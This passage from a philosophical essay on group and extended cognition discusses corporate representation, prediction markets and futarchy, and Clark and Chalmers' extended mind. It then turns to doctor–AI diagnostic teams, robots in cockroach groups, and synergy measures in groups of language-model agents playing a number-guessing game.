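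Huebner argues instead that Rupert's demand would prove too much. His example is Amanda, who sees her mother in the doorway of a bar. To recognise her, Amanda needs both a visual representation of the face and a feeling of familiarity. The evidence comes from Capgras syndrome, in which people see a parent or spouse clearly but insist that the person is an impostor. The most widely accepted explanation is that the brain has failed to bind the visual representation to the emotional response.

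Amanda's belief that this is her mother therefore depends on representations in several subsystems and on rules for combining them. Huebner argues that the existence of lower-level representations can't by itself make higher-level ones superfluous. If we concluded that a company has no representations of its own because its employees' representations and the rules connecting them explain its behaviour, we would also have to conclude that Amanda has no representation of her mother, which he considers absurd.

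This is a good reply to the demand in its general form, but it works better for some companies than for others. Neither Amanda's visual system nor her feeling of familiarity has the belief that her mother is at the door. But an employee often has the same belief that we want to ascribe to the company. When a chief executive expects a rival to enter the market and orders a price cut, saying that the company expects this too adds nothing to the explanation. The comparison with Amanda works much better for the valve database, where the components are different from the result.

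Capgras syndrome also counts against the collective knowledge doctrine as a description of companies. A person with the syndrome may have a good visual representation of her mother and an emotional system that could respond to her, yet she doesn't believe that the woman in front of her is her mother, because the two aren't working together. We wouldn't combine the contents of her subsystems and conclude that she knows who the woman is. If companies are like minds in the way Huebner proposes, a company whose engineer and salesperson never share their two temperatures doesn't know that the valve will fail.

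Huebner also considers a worry that he develops from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Information in a large organisation is scattered, changes quickly and is often contradictory. If it all goes to a central planner, the decision seems to be the planner's own rather than the organisation's, and it may come too late. Huebner replies that brains probably have no central planner. Different parts of the brain settle different questions, and no inner observer has to recheck their conclusions. He thinks a ship's captain is likewise just one more subsystem, which uses the position fix to steer. This account removes the need for all the information to come together in one place, but the parts still have to affect one another somewhere.

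### What evidence could settle

Several parts of this dispute are about facts. A researcher could find out whether a company has a state that combines what its employees know, and whether changing that state would change what the company does. Economists can test whether a theory that mentions only individuals predicts prices as well as one that ascribes expectations to the firm. Nobody has yet established how much a model of human memory has to change to fit a company's records, but that is an empirical question too.

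Evidence can't settle as much about where to draw the lines. Two people could agree about everything that happens inside the valve company, including how much its database has in common with a human memory, and still disagree about whether that is enough for both to count as cognitive. Rupert's standard constrains this choice by tying it to successful science, but it doesn't specify exactly how small a tweak has to be.

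Rupert's 2019 objection is therefore stronger against the claim that companies literally have beliefs like ours than against the claim that they have internal representations, which don't have to work like human beliefs. Rupert could reply that "representation" may be another word like "jade", covering brain states, stock counts and pencil lines that have little in common. He could be right, and that would be a good reason not to apply findings about human memory to a stock count, but the supermarket would still order more milk when the count fell.

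## A prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a specified event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a drought next summer costs 60 cents, someone who thinks a drought is 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents per contract and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely has a reason to bet against it, which pushes the price down. People therefore often read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%. Unlike a fall in a supermarket's stock count, which triggers an order, a change in this price doesn't have to trigger any particular action.

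The idea that prices can pool information is older than these markets. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among its members. If a source of tin disappears, a few people who know about it start buying elsewhere, the price rises, and users around the world economise on tin. Hardly any of them need to know what happened. Hayek argued that "one single mind" with all the information might have reached the same result.

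### Traders who bet by the Kelly rule

Hayek did not work out how a single price would combine conflicting opinions. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, did so for traders who follow the Kelly rule. Gamblers who stake everything on each favourable bet will sooner or later lose everything, while those who always stake the same small sum miss out on compound growth. The Kelly rule sets the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a trader thinks an event has probability p and the price m is lower than p, the trader spends this fraction of their wealth on contracts:

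(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is lower than m, the trader instead stakes (m − p)/m of their wealth against the event.

Suppose a market has only two traders. Ana has $60 and thinks a drought is 80% likely, and Ben has $40 and thinks it is 30% likely. At a price of 60 cents, the rule tells Ana to spend half her money, and her $30 buys 50 contracts. Ben also stakes half of his, and his $20 buys 50 contracts against a drought at 40 cents each. The two sides match, so the market settles at this price. It is also the average of their beliefs, weighted by their shares of the wealth:

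0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the price equals this weighted average for any number of Kelly bettors if each takes the price as given.

If the drought comes, Ana collects $50 and still has the $30 she didn't bet, which gives her 0.8 of the wealth and leaves Ben with 0.2. If they then bet on the following summer with the same beliefs, the price will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If there is no drought, Ana ends up with 0.3 of the wealth and Ben with 0.7, and the next price will be 0.45.

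Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, produces the same numbers. Suppose a scientist is unsure whether the yearly chance of a drought is 80% or 30%, and gives these hypotheses weights of 0.6 and 0.4. After a drought, the rule changes the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.60 = 0.8, which equals Ana's new share of the wealth.

The scientist has learned something from the drought, but Ana and Ben have not changed their minds. Beygelzimer and colleagues show the same thing in a simulation of 100 traders who start with equal wealth and hold fixed, randomly chosen beliefs. The price closely follows how often the event has happened so far, purely because money moves from less accurate traders to more accurate ones.

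They also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chooses to make the market predict badly. The prices always assign a whole run of wet and dry summers at least 0.4 times the probability that Ben assigns it, and at least 0.6 times the probability that Ana assigns it. So if either of them is an excellent forecaster, the market can't do much worse over a long run.

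### Manski's objection

Real traders may not follow the Kelly rule. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers traders who care only about their expected winnings and so put their whole budget on whichever side looks favourable. The price then equals the share of the money held by traders who think the event's probability is higher than the price.

With Ana and Ben, this happens to give 0.60 again, because Ana has 60% of the money. But suppose she raises her estimate of the chance of a drought to 90%. Under the Kelly rule, the price would rise to 0.66. Under Manski's assumptions, it would stay at 0.60, because she was already betting everything she had. In his model, a price of 0.60 shows only that the average belief is between 0.36 and 0.84.

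In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) reply that Manski's case is extreme. They calculate prices for traders with various attitudes to risk and find that the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief when beliefs are moderately spread out. The gap is larger for traders who ignore risk, as Manski's do, and grows as beliefs spread out further.

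*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post responding to Manski's first draft, gives a more basic reply. Supporters of these markets want a good prediction of the event, and a price can be one without matching the average belief. Manski has described a way for the price to be badly wrong if it represents the traders' average opinion, but if it represents the chance of a drought, the average opinion is only one way to reach a good answer. His result is still awkward if the price represents the chance of a drought, because a price that doesn't move when Ana gets better evidence has lost some information about the weather.

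### What the market does with its price

Even so, prediction markets do well on the test of information. *Futarchy*, a short manifesto by the economist Robin Hanson, cites betting markets that beat opinion polls at predicting US elections and others that beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

A price can also be wrong. One surprising outcome doesn't prove that it is, since an event with a 60% chance often fails to happen. If the yearly chance of a drought is really 20%, Ben will gradually win nearly all the money and the price will approach 0.30. It can't fall below 0.30 while the two traders keep their beliefs, so it will be too high every year.

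The market also does fairly well on the test of level. Neither Ana nor Ben thinks the chance is 60%, and the price improves with experience while their opinions stay the same. A market also avoids the difficulty that the three judges had with their contract case. If the judges were equally rich Kelly bettors, a market would give their opinions equal weight and produce probabilities of 2/3 for a valid contract, 2/3 for a breach and 1/3 for liability. These are consistent, since a valid contract and a breach can each be likely without being likely to occur together. The contradiction returns only if someone counts each probability above one half as a yes and the rest as a no.

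The case has problems when it comes to use, although the price certainly affects the traders. If the exchange displayed 70 cents by mistake, Ana would want only about 29 contracts, while Ben would want to bet against about 76. The two sides would no longer match, and the price would fall back towards 60 cents. Many traders also treat the price as evidence. Someone who thinks a drought is 80% likely but gives equal weight to a price of 60 cents will bet as if the chance were 70%. The price also helps determine who has influence next time, because the wealth calculation divides by it.

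The price has more effect than the average temperature did in the building with ten separate heaters, but all these effects are further bets and prices. The market doesn't store water or plant a hardier crop when the price of a drought contract goes up. A farmer might, but then the farmer is the one using the price. One could reply that keeping an accurate estimate is itself something the market does, and that the price contributes to this. That seems a fair description of a learning process, but it doesn't show that the market uses the estimate for anything else.

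Even outsiders seem to use these prices less than enthusiasts once hoped. *Mantic Monday* (2026), a column by a long-standing supporter, reports that trading had grown from millions to billions of dollars a month, mostly through gambling. Sport accounted for 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi, one of the two largest exchanges in the column. Early in 2026, a market gave a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would be out by February, but news reports on the protests there didn't mention this figure. The columnist trusts the figure but suspects that such probabilities change few decisions.

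Pettit denies that a market is an agent, because it lacks the organisation to form purposes or representations. He seems right about purposes. Ana and Ben both want money, but they are not jointly trying to bring about any result, and each gains only if the other loses. Thicke (2018), in *Market epistemology*, disagrees about representations, arguing that markets have beliefs, some of them reliable and true, and can therefore sometimes know things. The price of the drought contract partly supports both views, because it has much of what a representation needs, but the market has no purpose for which to use it.

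Hayek's tin market is a harder case for Pettit, because the people who respond to the price also do something about the shortage. If a false rumour about a mine raised the price, thousands of factories would economise on tin even though it was plentiful, and most of their managers would never have heard the rumour. A mistake would then seem to be guiding the whole tin trade. Pettit could answer that each factory is pursuing its own profit and that the trade as a whole is not trying to do anything. On Shea's account of error, whether the trade has made a mistake would depend on whether some process has stabilised it because it allocates tin well, and Hayek's essay does not settle this.

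### Binding decisions to prices

In futarchy, a system of government Hanson proposed, market estimates would determine which policies become law. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and traders bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. Each proposal has two sets of bets, one on welfare if it becomes law and one on welfare if it doesn't. The market cancels the bets whose condition turns out to be false and returns the money. A proposal becomes law if the prices clearly show higher expected welfare with it than without it.

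No country has tried this, but some small organisations have. In *My Best Idea* (2026), an essay marking thirty years since he first posted the idea, Hanson writes that trials have begun only in the last few years. Most recent trials involve DAOs, or decentralised autonomous organisations, which keep their funds and many of their rules in software on a blockchain. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, a report from October 2026, counts 22 DAOs governed by markets of this kind, with $50.5 million between them.

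One of them, MetaDAO, also provides the markets for others. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* explains that each proposal opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market. When MetaDAO applies this to its own token, META, the price in the pass market estimates what META will be worth if the proposal passes, and the price in the fail market estimates what META will be worth if the proposal fails. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, trading normally lasts three days, and a proposal passes only if the token's average price is at least 3% higher in the pass market than in the fail market. If META averages $5.00 in the fail market, it must average at least $5.15 in the pass market. A proposal to build a product called Futard.io failed under this procedure.

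This looks like the step from ten separate heaters to a central boiler. Changing the average price from $5.10 to $5.20 changes what the organisation does, even if every member's opinion of the proposal stays the same. MetaDAO averages the price over time partly to protect against certain attacks, which would be pointless if the decision didn't depend on the price. The prices can also be wrong about what META will be worth. Software compares them, so no official has to form a belief about the proposal.

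People still have some control. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* lists no officers and describes all decisions as going through the markets, but it also describes a shared account, directed by MetaDAO's service company, from which a group of keyholders can upgrade the software and cancel or remove proposals. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually. The keyholders' powers don't obviously stop the representation from belonging to the organisation, just as being able to switch off a boiler doesn't make its owner the one who measures the temperature. But if the keyholders often overruled the prices, their own beliefs would explain much more of what the organisation did.

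People also choose the questions. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of parties might decide how a futarchy market works and which values it serves, even if the members approve the arrangement in a routine vote. This weakens the claim that the organisation is decentralised, but it also supplies the goal that the market lacked. Under futarchy, members or their representatives set the goal, traders supply the estimates, and the rule connects them. That closely matches List and Pettit's three conditions for agency. An organisation that contains a market can therefore be an agent even if Pettit is right about markets.

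### A forecast or an effect

It is less clear what the difference between the two prices represents. The organisation uses it to estimate what the proposal would cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay by the blogger Dynomight, objects that such prices reflect what one should expect on learning that a proposal has passed, which may differ from what the proposal would cause.

Suppose META will be worth $6 if the organisation's finances are sound and $4 if they aren't, and a proposal to redesign the logo wouldn't affect that value. Traders can't see the accounts, but they expect the keyholders to cancel the proposal if the finances are bad and expect it to pass otherwise. Passing would then be a sign of sound finances, so the pass price would approach $6 and the fail price $4. The organisation would adopt the new logo as if it raised the token's value by half.

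In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson argues that making prices conditional on random decisions solves the problem. If a coin toss decided whether to adopt the logo, its adoption would reveal nothing about the accounts, so any remaining difference between the prices would have to come from the logo. The organisation would have to decide some real proposals at random, including a few that look bad, or traders would have no reason to take those bets seriously.

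Dynomight's objection is serious for anyone deciding whether to adopt futarchy, but it is weaker against the claim that the organisation has a representation. The rule exists to select proposals that raise the token's value, and it uses the price difference to measure that effect, so the logo case is naturally described as an error. A prediction market without the rule would have produced the same two prices, and they would have been good forecasts.

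## A person with a notebook, and a person with an AI system

An organisation that binds its decisions to a market gets its goal from its members and its estimates from prices. Similarly, a person who relies on a written record supplies the wishes, and the record supplies some of the facts. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that such a record can be part of the person's mind.

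### Inga and Otto

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, reads the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

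This rests on the parity principle, which Theiner and colleagues later adapted to groups. Under this principle, if something in the world works in a way that we would readily call part of a thought process if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thought process. Clark and Chalmers give a real example from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, whereas choosing and pressing the button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to move one they already know will fit.

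Otto's entry does well on three of the four tests. It carries information about where the museum is, as long as he accurately records what he learns. To show that the entry matters, Clark and Chalmers imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto to 51st, and only the notebooks can explain the difference. Twin Otto's entry is also plainly wrong.

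The test of level is harder. Once Otto has read the entry, he has an ordinary belief in his head, which explains the rest of his walk just as the caretaker's belief explained why the boiler was lit. The entry can add to the explanation only before he reads it. Even then, a sceptic can say that Otto merely believed the address was in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers call this "one step too many", since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. The sceptic's longer explanation has the advantage of showing why Otto would be lost without his notebook. Clark and Chalmers could answer that Inga would be lost too if a surgeon tampered with her brain.

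*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes a narrow version of the idea, in which the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind, from a broader version, in which Otto and the notebook together form a hybrid system. Clark and Chalmers accept the narrow version and conclude that Otto himself extends beyond his skin. The test of level requires only the broader version, because a representation can belong to the hybrid system whether or not it belongs to Otto.

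### Why the pencil doesn't think

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse extended-mind theorists of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that a tool is part of someone's thinking from its close connection to the thinker. Nerves, for example, are closely connected to the muscles they drive but aren't part of them.

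Adams and Aizawa think a process is cognitive because of the kind of process it is, not because of what it is connected to. They propose that cognition involves representations that don't get their meaning from convention, and particular kinds of causal process. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, so on their view maintaining them is not a cognitive process.

Clark replies that the parts of a thinking system don't have to think. A single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think that there is a spiral in front of the monkey, yet it can be part of a system that does. Coupling is supposed to make the notebook part of Otto's system, not a thinker, and only the right kind of coupling does this. Clark also imagines Martians who can store exact images of pages in their brains and read them later. We would surely count these images as part of a Martian's memory,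 even though the writing in them is conventional. It then seems arbitrary to exclude Otto's notebook from his memory because it is outside his skin.

The Martian example answers the demand about meaning well, but it doesn't fully answer the demand about causal processes. Adams and Aizawa point out that tools process information in many different ways, few of them much like the brain's, and doubt that one science could cover both brains and tools. Like Rupert's worry about jade, this counts against treating Otto's entry and Inga's memory as the same kind of state. Some defenders of the extended mind no longer claim that the two are the same kind. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theorists who hold that tools extend thinking by complementing the brain and need not work as it does.

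The example of the nerve and the muscle is also compatible with the broader version of the idea. A nerve cell is not part of the muscle fibres it drives, but physiologists treat the cell and its fibres together as a motor unit, which does something that neither could do alone. Similarly, the notebook might not be part of Otto, even though both are parts of a system that keeps track of addresses.

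### Where the mind would stop

If a notebook can be part of a mind, it isn't clear what can't be. Rupert raised this worry in 2004 with the example of a phone book, whose owner might seem to know every number in it. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) calls the problem "cognitive bloat". Its example is a scholar who keeps consulting Google and Wikipedia while writing a paper, and whose mind would then seem to include those sites' servers.

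Clark and Chalmers limit how far minds spread into tools by listing what makes Otto's case clear. He rarely acts on a matter covered by the notebook without consulting it, he can easily get the information, and he trusts it automatically. Each entry is also there because he consciously endorsed it at some point. They expect the internet to fail several of these conditions for most people. Clark adds in his reply to Adams and Aizawa that he and Chalmers never claimed minds extend into tools all the time.

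The condition of past endorsement is a major reason to exclude the phone book, since someone might always carry one and trust it completely without ever having considered most of its numbers. But Clark and Chalmers are least sure of this condition, because people might acquire some beliefs subliminally. The test of use also excludes phone numbers that nobody will look up, because altering them changes nothing, as with a company's unread records. Altering an entry in Otto's notebook, by contrast, changes what he does whenever the subject comes up.

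Other people can also serve the same role as the notebook. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might store that person's beliefs about their favourite meals. A waiter, unlike a notebook, can also recommend a different meal.

### Systems that answer back

An AI system is more like the waiter. It produces sentences that its user has never seen, so the user can't have already endorsed them. Trusting it automatically is also a much worse idea than trusting one's own notes automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes automatic endorsement as the main way that teams of people and AI systems fail, and concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". It prefers the term "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, for systems that add to a person's abilities without requiring such trust. One danger is that the person's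 own abilities may waste away.

Clark is more optimistic. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark says he expects people to routinely extend their minds with more personalised AI. He discusses the subject at length in his 2025 article *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he holds that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", habits that keep the thinking they hand over from damaging the thinking they still do. New Scientist reports that he also worries about depending on online services that could become unavailable.

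This hygiene is in some tension with the original conditions, because Otto trusts his notebook without questioning it. One way to reconcile them would be to do the scrutiny earlier, by testing a system carefully on one kind of task and then trusting it automatically on that task alone. The person would have endorsed the source but not each answer, which is roughly how most people treat their own memory.

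*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes different conditions. An AI system becomes part of its user's cognition if the two adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the mental function it takes over, and the two are causally coupled. Anyone who accepts that a mental state is defined by its role but rejects this conclusion has to identify something that a system meeting all three conditions lacks. Such a system could lack a group-level representation, meaning one that belongs to the person and the AI together. For example, a person and a scheduling assistant could adapt to each other for years while every fact about the schedule stayed either in the person's head or in the assistant's records.

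In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) put the AI system in Otto's position instead. They built Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy with the help of a database of 58 of his publications. An app converts each question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, finds the stored passages with the most similar numbers, and sends them to the model along with the question. The retrieved text clearly affected the answers. The model could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the app searched single paragraphs, but when the app searched longer sections, it found nothing about Lolo and the model's answer did not reflect that Clark had a cat.

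Smart and colleagues still doubt that the model has an extended memory like Otto's, because Otto chooses to open his notebook, while the app starts each search for the model. They note that newer models can start searches themselves, which removes this difficulty, and they don't all agree on how serious it was. The difficulty matters mainly to the narrow version of the idea, which needs a particular owner for the memory. The app, the model and the database together use the paragraph about Lolo regardless of which one starts the search.

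### Three criteria for a hybrid agent

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* proposes three criteria for people and machines working together as a collective agent. Goal alignment means the components serve the same goals, including the human members' deeper values. Functional complementarity means they contribute different abilities and together do what none could do alone. Stable interactivity means they stay reliably coupled and keep adjusting to each other as conditions change.

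The article considers two objections, one of which is cognitive bloat, taken partly from Rupert. He argues that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For example, old memories can interfere with new ones, and people remember information better if they produced it themselves. The article answers that an AI system is not a passive store like a notebook, because its user's feedback reshapes it and its output influences the user. It also counts a component as part of the agent only if the component is deeply embedded in the system's processing and indispensable to it, which would exclude the scholar's search engine. But an AI system can adapt to its user without having a humanlike memory, so Rupert's objection still partly applies.

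The other objection is that people and AI systems can't understand each other, so the system can only ever be a tool. A judge sentencing a defendant, for example, may have to decide whether the defendant's remorse is sincere, and critics say this takes lived experience, which an AI system doesn't have. The article replies that judges also infer remorse from outward signs, often with bias, and that collective agency requires reliable responses to one another, not shared experience. The reply seems right about representation. None of the four tests requires shared experience, and the scouts in a bee swarm don't need to understand one another for their numbers to guide the swarm.

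### A doctor and a model that disagree

A doctor and an image-reading model examine the same scan. The model gives an 80% chance that a shadow on the lung is a tumour. The doctor thinks it is an old scar and puts the chance of a tumour at 10%. The pair's conclusion depends on how the hospital has arranged their work.

In the simplest arrangement, the doctor looks at the model's figure, decides it is too high, and reports a scar. The report guides the patient's treatment and could be wrong, but the doctor's belief explains it. The doctor uses the model as the caretaker used the dial, though the model is a better instrument.

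In another arrangement, the hospital's software averages the two estimates and books a biopsy if the result is above 30%. The average is 45%, so the software books one. Neither the doctor nor the model arrived at 45%, and the booking depends on that number rather than on either estimate alone. Such averages would be badly wrong if, for example, only 5% of patients with averages around 45% turned out to have tumours. The average passes the four tests about as well as the boiler's does, and one could again argue that the representation belongs to the software.

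The hospital could also send every scan on which the doctor and the model disagree to a second doctor. Neither can disagree alone, so the disagreement is clearly a state of the pair. It might represent that the scan is hard to read, and it would then be wrong whenever one of them had misread an easy scan. But it would not represent a tumour, and the second doctor's belief would settle the diagnosis.

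The article's criteria don't distinguish these arrangements. In all of them, the doctor and the model could share a goal, have complementary strengths and work together reliably for years. A good team can meet these criteria even if one member makes the whole judgment. The requirement that each component be indispensable distinguishes the arrangements better. A doctor who writes the report alone can do without the model, whereas the averaging software can't produce its score without both estimates.

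The article gives mixed answers about cases like this. It says that a hybrid becomes a collective agent only through "strong equivalence", in which continuous feedback joins the human and machine processes into one system. It says AI in medical diagnosis has only "weak equivalence", since its recommendations resemble a doctor's but it can't understand a patient's emotions or circumstances. Yet it later describes a radiologist and an AI system looking for tumours as an example of successful integration, because the radiologist learns how the system makes mistakes and the system improves with feedback. If the hospital's model stays fixed between updates, only the doctor is adapting, and the pair doesn't meet the article's standard for strong equivalence.

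### When two judgments are better than one

Suppose a doctor classifies 850 of 1,000 scans correctly, a model classifies 900 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 765 scans and both wrong on 15. They disagree on the other 220, and the model is right on 135 of these. A doctor who always defers to the model gets 900 scans right, the same as the model alone. One who settles disagreements by tossing a coin gets about 875. To do better than the model, the doctor has to settle more than 61% of the disagreements correctly.

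Automatic endorsement is therefore a poor condition for this kind of system. If the doctor trusted the AI system as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook, the doctor would have nothing to contribute. The pair benefits from having two members only if some part of it responds to signs that one of them is wrong.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes research on how well such groups do this as "in its infancy". The review defines a group's collective cognition as its capacity to pursue, as a unit, the goal people assembled it for. It sorts the evidence by task, because what helps with one task may hurt with another. In Shirado and Christakis's 2017 experiments, for instance, adding software bots to networks of people improved the groups' coordination. In work by McKee and colleagues, an AI planner raised cooperation by changing who was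 connected to whom.

Both results show that machines can change what a human group achieves, but they are weaker evidence of a shared representation, as are Hutchins's findings about organisation on ships.

Diagnosis is a better case, because the group has to combine judgments about a patient. Hemmatian and colleagues give the example of clinical teams that develop blind spots when they misjudge which member, human or machine, is responsible for which judgment. A doctor might assume, for example, that the model has checked the edges of a scan when its developers designed it to check only the centre. The team would then act as if someone had examined the whole scan.

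The review also reports that combining independent judgments makes a group more accurate, but that once people see one another's answers, their opinions converge, their collective error grows and they become overconfident. The same may apply to a doctor working with a model. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the doctor record an estimate before seeing the model's. Researchers could then compare the doctor's first estimate, the model's estimate and the final decision on the same scans, which would make it easier to find out what the pair adds.

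Even a clear improvement wouldn't show whether the combination passes the test of level. A doctor who settled three-quarters of the disagreements correctly would get 930 scans right, more than the doctor or the AI system could alone, but might do so just by considering both estimates and forming a belief. As with the tetras that each followed the light, good results don't show whether an individual or the whole system makes the judgment. To find out, researchers would have to change one component and see what happened to the rest.

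### Robots among cockroaches

Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) did something like this with insects in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, putting small robots among cockroaches that were choosing a shelter. Cockroaches like darkness and company, so a group tends to gather in one place, and each insect that settles there makes others more likely to stay. The cockroaches responded to the robots much as they did to one another. Scientific American's *Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds* quotes José Halloy, who coordinated the project, as saying that cockroaches suited the test better than ants or bees because their social structures are simpler.

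Without robots, a group of cockroaches offered a darker and a lighter shelter usually chose the darker one. When the group included a minority of robots programmed to prefer the lighter shelter, it ended up there 61% of the time, according to Nautilus' *Animals Bow to Their Mechanical Overlords*. The robots influenced the cockroaches only by changing how many animals and machines were in each shelter, which the cockroaches responded to.

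When the researchers changed the robots but kept the shelters and the cockroaches' own preferences the same, the mixed group's choice changed. This is better evidence on use than most studies of human–machine teams provide. The number in a shelter is a state of the whole group, much like the number of scouts at a nest site. It doesn't matter to a cockroach which members are robots.

It is harder to say whether a group that chose the lighter shelter made a mistake. If the number in a shelter stands for how good a hiding place it is for cockroaches, natural selection supplies the standard, and the group was wrong. By the standard of the robots' programmers, the group did what it should. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which places insect–robot groups and human–AI pairs in the same scheme, notes that it can be unclear where a hybrid system ends, because it may include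 the experimenters and their tools. If the researchers belong to the system, their purpose has some claim to set the standard. Otherwise, they misled the cockroaches into making a mistake.

Goal alignment matters to representation as well as to agency. A hospital's model might have learned to avoid missing tumours even if that means many unnecessary biopsies, while the doctor wants to avoid both. They could agree about everything visible on a scan and still make different recommendations. Until the hospital decided how to weigh a missed tumour against an unnecessary biopsy, there would be no single standard for judging the pair's recommendation right or wrong.

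## Language-model agents guessing a number together

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In every round, each agent proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. Unlike cockroaches in a shelter, which can sense one another, the agents did not know one another's guesses or how many agents were in the group. They all received the same feedback, either "too high" or "too low".

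The game is hard for agents that think alike. Suppose the target is 183 and every agent guesses the middle of the range that the feedback has left open. They all start with 25, which adds up to 250 and is too high. They then all try 12 (too low), 18 (too low), 21 (too high) and 19 (too high). Now they are stuck, because ten guesses of 18 make 180 and ten guesses of 19 make 190. To reach 183, three agents have to say 19 while the other seven say 18, and the feedback doesn't indicate which agents should choose which number.

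Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended this halving strategy. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, each agent had a persona and an instruction to think about what others might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, so any effect of the prompts was in how the groups played.

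### Information that no part carries alone

To find out whether a group was more than a collection of separate agents, Riedl looked for synergy, which is information about a target that several parts carry jointly and no part carries alone. The standard example is "exclusive or". Take two random bits, A and B, and let D be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. D is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. Learning A doesn't help anyone to predict D, because B is still equally likely to match A or not. Learning both bits settles the matter:

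I(A; D) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(B; D) = 1 − 1 = 0

I(A, B; D) = 1 − 0 = 1

All the information about D is therefore synergistic. If A, B and D were instead three copies of the same bit, A and B would each carry the whole bit about D, and that information would be redundant. Information that only one of them carried would be unique to it. A technique called partial information decomposition divides the total in this way:

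I(A, B; D) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

To apply this to the game, Riedl first subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 183, an equal share is 18.3, so a guess of 19 becomes +0.7. The ten deviations add up to the group's error, the difference between the total and the target. Riedl then reduces each number to "high" or "low", because a single game has too few rounds to support much finer categories.

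One of the measures takes every pair of agents and estimates the synergy in their current guesses about their next two guesses. The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs. Another measure compares the whole with its parts:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X_k now; V next)

Here V is the group's error and X_k is the deviation of agent k. A positive score means the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) describes a positive score as sufficient for emergence in this sense. A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that has it. If ten identical agents each carried one bit of information about the next error, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9.

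Riedl also asks how much information the guesses of three agents together give about the group's next error, and how much of it is missing from the most informative pair of those guesses.

Short, noisy series can seem synergistic by chance, so Riedl compares the scores with scores from shuffled data. The guesses can be laid out in a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. Shuffling the guesses within each row preserves the group's totals but removes any lasting differences between agents. Reordering short blocks of rounds preserves what happened within each block but disrupts coordination over longer periods. Comparing the results of the two shuffles shows whether a pattern depends more on who makes which guess or on when they make it.

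### What the groups did

The results differ by measure. The p-values below are the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-minus-parts score above shuffled baseline | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
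| Third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly (p = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

The instruction to think about others made the group as a whole much more predictable, but groups given it also showed the weakest evidence of synergy on both main measures. A third agent added almost no information beyond that from the best pair. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning themselves with the shared feedback rather than with particular partners. In that respect they resemble ten thermostats responding to the same cold weather, except that the agents' own guesses help produce the feedback.

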